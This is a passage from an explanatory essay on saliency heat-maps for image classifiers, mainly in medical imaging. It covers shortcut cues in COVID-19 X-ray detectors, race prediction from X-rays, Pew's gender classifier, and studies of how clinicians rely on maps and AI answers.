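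The network did well on new images from the dataset it had trained on, but lost half its performance on the other dataset. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset gave a similar result. DeGrave and colleagues checked several innocent explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so normal-looking lungs in some patients did not explain the drop.

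The heat-maps sometimes marked the lungs, as they should. They also often marked arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. The style of these letters differed between sources, and only the images from publications had arrows.

DeGrave and colleagues then used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which corresponds to real disease, but also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes show differences between the two sources of X-rays, whether or not the detector uses them. The detector usually assigned the altered images to their new class,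 but because the lungs and letters had changed together, this result doesn't show how much it relied on each.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the left-or-right letters on X-rays by swapping only those letters between a positive and a negative image. The letters typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other letters lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image, a position more typical of the positive source, also raised the odds.

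The case also shows why testing a detector at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still perform well in the test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. They measured the half that disappeared at the other hospital, but they inferred how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

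The more recent 2026 study of pneumonia maps in men and women, by Haupt and colleagues, suggested but did not test that breast shadows might contribute to the false alarms in healthy women. The kind of filling-in test that Jaheen ran on mammograms could check this. Until someone runs one, the role of breast shadows is unconfirmed, as the role of the letters was before the swap.

### Covering parts of a face

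Occlusion seems to avoid the gap between map and test, because it changes the image and records the classifier's answer. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used occlusion to show the public how a classifier sorts faces into men and women. The Center had built such classifiers to count men and women in online image searches, and *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) describes what it learnt from them.

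The Center trained 2,400 networks based on VGG-16, each on 602 pictures of men and 602 of women. The pictures came either from one of seven collections of faces or from a mixture of all seven. On a mixed test set, the networks trained on the mixture averaged 87% correct, against 74% to 82% for the others. Six of the eight kinds of training set produced networks better at recognising men than women, and the other two produced networks clearly better at recognising women. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, because a network with 76% correct might recognise 93% of the men and only 60% of the women.

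Pew Research Center's *How does a computer ‘see’ gender?* uses photographs of the Center's own staff for its heat maps. Each map marks where covering the photograph with a patch changes the answer from "man" to "woman" or the reverse. The Center's *Methodology* calls this analysis exploratory.

A map of changed answers is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how close the score was to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, and the hair and the jaw each add 2 to a score of 3 for "man". Covering either one leaves a score of 1, so the answer doesn't change and the map marks neither, although covering both would change it. In another photograph, where the hair and jaw also add 2 each but the score is 1, covering either one changes the answer, so the map marks both. A map of the change in score would show 2 for each region in both photographs, because the hair and jaw contribute the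 same amount in each.

Even with the scores, the test would show only that a region matters, not which of its properties matter. Covering the hair removes its length, its colour and the outline of the head together. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to change the length alone.

### Race in X-rays, with no region to point to

In the cases so far, the map led to something a person could name and edit, but in the next case it did not. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, including those from hospitals that supplied no training images, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

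Differences in body build, age, sex, disease and bone density did not explain how well the networks detected race. Body-mass index alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Dense bone looks bright on an X-ray, and bone density differs on average between groups, so the researchers cut off the brightest pixel values. The networks still reached 0.96 and 0.945 for Black patients in two large collections.

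In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, the team drew Grad-CAM heat-maps for randomly chosen patients of each race, including some whom the network had classified wrongly. Five radiologists examined the maps. No region stood out consistently, and the team called the maps "non-contributory".

They also covered the regions that the maps had marked and tested the network again. According to the published study, performance fell, but the area under the curve stayed at 0.67 or higher. Since 0.67 is much closer to guessing than the original results were, this doesn't mean that the maps were worthless. But the covering was crude, a rectangle big enough to include every pixel above a threshold. Only a comparison with equally large rectangles elsewhere would show whether the marked regions mattered more than others.

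In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine patches and trained new networks on images with one patch blacked out. The area under the curve was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever patch was missing. They then trained networks on a single patch, enlarged to full size. The table gives the results for distinguishing White patients from all others, with each value in the position of its patch.

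| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Banerjee and colleagues say that one patch was usually almost as good as the whole image, which is fair for the top row but overstates the results for the others. Like the retraining tests in the last section, this experiment measures the information in the image, so a network that sees the whole X-ray could still take most of its evidence from the top. The experiment does rule out a single letter or label in one corner as the only cue.

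The cue was also present in both coarse and fine detail. Networks could recognise race in X-rays after a filter had removed the fine detail, until the blurring became severe. They could also do so when the filter left only fine detail, even though the radiologists on the team could not tell that the resulting pictures were X-rays. A heatmap cannot show this, because both kinds of detail occur in the same places.

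### Why spread-out cues leave little on the map

Suppose the evidence is spread across the whole image, so that each of nine patches adds about 1 to the score, and the bias is −4. The score is about 5, which gives a probability of 0.993. Covering any one patch lowers the score to about 4 and the probability to 0.982, so no patch looks important in an occlusion test. A correct map has nearly the same value in all nine patches.

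If the contributions vary slightly, say from 0.98 to 1.02, the usual rescaling turns 0.98 into 0 and 1.02 into 1. The map then has a bright red patch and a dark blue one, and a reader will look for something special in the red patch, even though the two contributions differ by only 4%. A spread-out cue can therefore produce a map that looks sharply focused on a place with no special importance.

Brightness, contrast and sharpness are cues of this kind, and they are common in medical images because they depend on the equipment. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness can also act as shortcuts in the COVID-19 X-rays. They propose training separate "detective" models to find such shortcuts. Erasing every letter and arrow from the X-rays would leave these differences in place. The maps by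 DeGrave and colleagues therefore revealed some of the ways the sources could differ, but a map with no heat on the letters would not have ruled out other shortcuts.

Most of the shortcuts that maps have helped to find are small objects that are easy to name. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks beside skin lesions and the chest tubes from the pneumothorax example. To test whether the tubes acted as a shortcut, the study left out the X-rays that showed them, and its networks performed worse.

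An auditor can test the effect of a whole-image property, such as brightness or blur, by changing it by the same amount in all the test images and recording how the scores for "present" and "absent" cases change. The filters in the race study did something similar. This works only for properties the auditor has thought of, and the map offers little help in thinking of them.

### What the map of a group label shows

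Even a perfectly faithful map of a detector for "doctor", "woman" or "Black" has a limited meaning, because of what training rewards. For a yes-or-no question, the score that minimises the cross-entropy is

$$z^*(x)=\ln\frac{p(x\mid y=1)}{p(x\mid y=0)}+\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} .$$

The first term compares how common images like $x$ are among the training pictures of the two groups, and the second depends only on the sizes of the groups. The formula does not include what makes someone a member. A feature counts whenever it is more common in one group than in the other, whatever the reason, and adds nothing if it is equally common in both, however typical it is.

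For example, the doctor and nurse classes had equal numbers of pictures, so the second term is zero. Women appeared in 22% of the doctor pictures and 93% of the nurse pictures. If gender were independent of the other cues, an ideal detector would subtract 1.4 from the "doctor" score for a woman and add 2.4 for a man. In a training set balanced by gender, both numbers would be zero. The change in the maps after retraining fits this, although the meaning of "doctor" stayed the same.

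The comparison group matters as much. Suppose a hospital corridor is visible behind 40% of the doctors and 40% of the nurses. The corridor then adds nothing to the score for "doctor". If the comparison group were lawyers, with a hospital corridor in 0.5% of their pictures, it would add 4.4. For the same photograph of a doctor, a faithful map would highlight the corridor when the detector compares doctors with lawyers but not when it compares them with nurses, because the map shows how these doctors differ from the comparison group.

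Labels such as gender and race may also not match the person. Pew Research Center points out that its classifiers go by outward appearance, give only two answers and cannot account for gender identity. It adds that if every man in the training pictures wore glasses, a network might treat glasses as a strong sign of a man. A map highlighting the glasses would then correctly show what the network relied on, but it would not be evidence about men in general.

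Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and their labels record what patients said about themselves. An X-ray can only contain features that correlate with those labels in a particular group of patients, and these features may differ from one kind of scan to another. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, at more than one institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that were more common in one group. Gichoya and colleagues tested several such characteristics in X-rays and found that they explained little, but both studies may be right about the kind of image they used.

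A map of a disease detector can't show whether the detector uses race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays, froze its filters and trained a new last layer to predict race. For Black patients the area under the curve was 0.86, so the feature maps contained a lot of information about race. The team thinks such networks probably use this information when they diagnose, but the experiment doesn't show that, because the new layer had its own weights and the original layer may have given those features little weight. If the same part of the lung carries signs of both pneumonia and race, heat there on a pneumonia map could come from either. Comparing the detector's errors between groups of patients would be more informative.

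### Which maps get published

The famous cases, such as the copyright tag on a horse, show that heat-maps can lead someone to a shortcut, but not how often this happens. Maps with no clear pattern are rarely published, so nobody knows how many investigators looked at maps and found nothing, or followed a bright spot that turned out to be irrelevant.

The same problem arises within a paper. Suppose that in 2% of pictures the hottest spot on the map lands, by chance, on an irrelevant object such as a watch or a light switch. A test set of 1,000 pictures then has about 20 such cases, more than enough to fill a figure. Reassuring examples are just as easy to find. The almost blank maps in the prostate study described earlier came from the normal cases with the lowest scores, where a blank map was most likely.

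Selection also affects which classifier people see. Pew Research Center trained 300 networks on the mixed collection and made its face maps with the most accurate one, which got 90% right. That was a sensible choice for a demonstration, but the other 299 had trained on different samples of faces and may have relied on other features.

Some of the studies above did more to avoid this. Lapuschkin and colleagues published the average map for each class as well as the striking examples. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's average map was hot along the bottom of the picture and in the lower left corner, so the focus on the tag was not limited to one photograph. Banerjee and colleagues chose their patients at random and reported that the maps had not helped. If they had searched for the clearest maps instead, they could probably have found a few with a bright spot on the collarbone and offered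 a plausible explanation based on bone density.

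## Studies of people who use the maps

In medicine, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the network's answer and perhaps a heat-map. A doctor reading X-rays has no time to edit images or retrain networks, and can only look at the map and decide whether to believe the answer. The map is useful if doctors who see it judge the answer better than doctors who see the answer alone.

Maps can help people judge better in four ways: by making their final decisions more accurate, helping them catch more of the network's errors, matching their trust to the network's quality, or reducing the time they spend on each case. A gain in one can hide a loss in another. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 scans, and its heat-maps make doctors 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. The doctors then get 8 more of those 80 scans right and 2 more of the other 20 wrong. Their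 accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, even though they catch fewer of the network's errors.

The comparison that researchers choose determines which of these outcomes they can measure.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| No AI, then the answer and map together | The effect of both, but not the map's share |
| The answer, then the map, for the same readers | The map's share, mixed with the effect of another look at the image |
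| Random groups, one with the answer and one with the answer and map | The map's effect on accuracy and time |
| The same groups, with some answers deliberately wrong | The map's effect on catching errors |
| A questionnaire | Reported trust |

People's reported trust in AI can differ from how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

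### A randomised study with biased AI

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to groups and included deliberately wrong AI predictions. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, they surveyed physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group of 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with heat-maps, and another of 231 saw only the predictions.

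McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports the main results. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat-maps and by 4.4 points with them. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat-maps and by 9.1 points with them. Adding heat-maps to the biased model improved accuracy by 2.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures), which was not statistically significant. Even if the improvement is real, the maps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

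The maps did show signs of the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to recognise the bias, a clinician has to guess that the model is responding to bone density and realise that it is little help in explaining why the patient can't breathe.

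With the biased model, clinicians were slightly more accurate with the maps than without them. If the maps had simply made them agree more with the AI, their accuracy should have fallen further. However, the difference is too uncertain to rule out some harm. The setting was also artificial, because the clinicians could not examine a patient or ask for another test.

### Recognising a faulty model

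Adebayo and colleagues had 200 people do the task of a developer checking a model before release, which differs from a doctor's task of checking one answer. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

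| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat-maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for human concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty models conclusively. Among informed participants, only the concept scores did.

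This judgment of the heat-maps is a little harsh. Uninformed participants rated the shortcut model one point lower with heat-maps than with predictions alone, a difference marked as significant in the paper. Their rating with heat-maps was 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps made them doubtful but did not make them say no. Doubt may be enough if it leads a developer to run further tests, but a doubtful developer may release the model anyway. The models classified images into ten breeds, so the study gives little evidence about how people read the map of a detector with one output.

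### Radiographers looking for fractures

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied a convolutional network that classified X-rays of the arm and hand as showing pathology or not. The 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each received three examinations at random from a set of 21. They said whether each image showed pathology, then answered again after seeing a heat-map. After seeing all the images in an examination, they received the network's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

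| Examinations | Before any AI | After the heat-map | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
| Network right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| Network wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Pathology present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| Pathology absent | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

Rainey and colleagues say that readers' accuracy generally fell when they saw the heat-map and rose again when they saw the network's answer. Over all examinations the heat-map made almost no difference, but the fall was statistically significant where pathology was present. The researchers suggest that coarse maps may have confused readers. The network's misses could also have contributed. In one examination with a fracture, the network was 99.3% confident that there was no pathology, and a map of such an answer gives a reader little reason to look at the fracture.

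The rise after participants saw the answer is hard to interpret. They judged single images in the first two steps and the whole examination in the last, so by then they had also seen more views of the bone. The heat-map always came first, so nobody saw the answer without it. The study shows what a heat-map does for someone who doesn't yet know the answer, but most software doesn't present heat-maps that way.

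Conditions were poor in other ways too. The network was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, and 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone. The participants' initial accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They might have done better with a clear map on a larger screen.

### What the map adds to the answer

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. One of these studies nearly isolated the map's contribution. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that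 the explanations prompted were wrong.

Judging by these numbers, the maps also seem to have rarely changed a neurosurgeon's decision. If all 35 neurosurgeons graded all 25 scans, an increase of 0.8 percentage points is a net gain of about 7 decisions out of 875. Since 69% of changes were for the better and 31% for the worse, about 18 changes would produce that gain, or roughly one in every 50 decisions.

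The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved clinical decisions. It cites this study as an example because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction rather than the heat-map. Counting favourable studies therefore overstates the benefit of heat-maps if some of those studies compare AI plus a map with no AI at all.

Other studies in the review found no benefit. In a study of orthopaedists, adding coloured saliency maps to AI predictions did not improve the 16 readers' accuracy. In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when given an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19. The second study took place during real clinical work, but it tested the predictions and maps together. If the physicians ignored the predictions, the maps were unlikely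 to affect their diagnoses.

### How a plausible map can support a wrong answer

People may treat heat in a sensible place as confirmation of the answer. It confirms very little if wrong answers produce sensible maps almost as often as right ones. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time, and its heat falls on a plausible spot in 70% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A plausible map then raises the probability that the answer is right only from 80% to

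$$\frac{0.8\times0.7}{0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.6}\approx 82\%.$$

A doctor who becomes nearly certain after seeing a plausible map has read far too much into it. False alarms are particularly likely to come with plausible maps, because the network often reacts to something that resembles a lesion. When the network misses a lesion, a blank map may also wrongly reassure the doctor.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this the "illusion of interpretability" and warns, without measuring this effect, that persuasive but unreliable maps may increase misplaced trust. An experiment has to separate the map's effect from the effect of the wrong answer itself, which can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. When the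 suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The evidence that maps fail to correct over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that they cause it. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heat-maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. An eye-tracking study found that physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In one study that does suggest harm, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when the AI added maps of the tumour's location than when it gave the simplest output. The review also cites a study in which ten clinicians followed 86% of an AI's predictions, even on cases deliberately included because the AI was wrong. But compliance was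 high with every type of explanation, so this doesn't show that heat-maps raised it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports accuracy and confidence separately. Participants solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, with an AI model's answer, and with an explanation of that answer, which was either an occlusion heat-map or a written rationale. Accuracy rose after the answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after the explanation. This is consistent with the illusion, but visual puzzles are very different from scans, and an extra chance to think about a problem may raise confidence by itself.

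### Trust can rise or fall for good reasons

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that assessed trust found that explanations increased it. The increase is beneficial only if the AI deserves more trust than people gave it before. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood the explanations, so favourable questionnaire answers may partly reflect misunderstanding.

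Falling trust can be a sensible reaction to a network that is often wrong. In the fracture study, the network was wrong almost half the time. After using it, students' average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and radiographers' fell from 3.9 to 3.2. The study had no group that saw no heat-maps, so it can't show whether the maps helped people notice how often the network was wrong. The network's errors still misled the students more than the radiographers. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points over the whole procedure, compared with 4.3 for the radiographers.

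In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists saw maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and highlighting in the wrong places. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. This shows that clinicians don't accept every coloured overlay, but a poor map could also make them reject an accurate model.

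### When pointing to a place helps

A reader can miss a lesion by never looking at it, or by looking at it and judging it harmless. A heat-map can help with the first mistake by drawing attention to the spot, which the reader can then check directly. For this purpose, the map only has to highlight the lesion, even if it doesn't accurately show how the network reached its answer.

The most favourable result comes from a yes-or-no detection task. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to 1 per pass through the images, and reading time fell by about 25%. The maps localised lesions unusually well, with their peaks on the lesion 91% of the time.

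However, the radiologists always read the images with maps second. They had already seen every image once, which could make them faster and more accurate. A fairer design would have half of the readers start with the maps. Adding a group that saw only the network's answers would show whether the maps were needed. With three readers, the result may also depend on their individual habits.

A map can also draw attention to a feature that an expert already knows how to interpret. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared two groups of clinicians. Both saw an AI's diagnosis of a genetic syndrome from a face, and one group also saw explanations. For one person with Noonan syndrome, the group with explanations improved more and became more confident. An expert on the team thought that heat around the eyes had emphasised their downward slant, a classic sign of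 the syndrome. The team picked this image because the two groups differed strongly on it, so it shows a possible benefit but not how common that benefit is.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises two other favourable studies. In one, by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to local features than with explanations based on typical examples. This shows that the type of explanation matters, but not whether an explanation helps more than the answer alone. In the other, by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. In the fracture study, by contrast, qualified radiographers gained more than students from the heat-map and answer together (7.5 points compared with 4.4).

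*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* showed clinicians 20 chest X-rays and asked whether a pneumothorax was present. It then added the AI's annotation and asked whether they would order a CT scan. According to its title, the outcome was "redirecting rather than reducing chest CT use". Because the second question was about ordering a scan, the study measures a practical decision but not whether the diagnosis became more accurate.

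### Would better maps change the results?

Some of the disappointing results may be due to poor maps. In one of the reviewed studies, radiologists gave heat-maps of prostate scans low ratings mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Another study, with 16 clinicians, found higher accuracy with class activation maps from lower layers of the network, so the choice of layer can also matter to the people using the maps. Sharper or more faithful maps might therefore help even where SmoothGrad or coarse Grad-CAM maps failed.

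Poor software can't explain all the null results. In the experiment with 92 radiologists, the researchers designed the explanations by hand, and the heat-maps still did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

Better localisation may not be enough either. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested maps at three sites without human readers, using two network architectures and three explanation methods. It concluded that overlap between a map and the annotated disease should not count as evidence that the diagnosis is correct. If a network's maps are equally well localised for right and wrong answers, even a perfectly attentive doctor can't use the location of the highlighted area to tell those answers apart.
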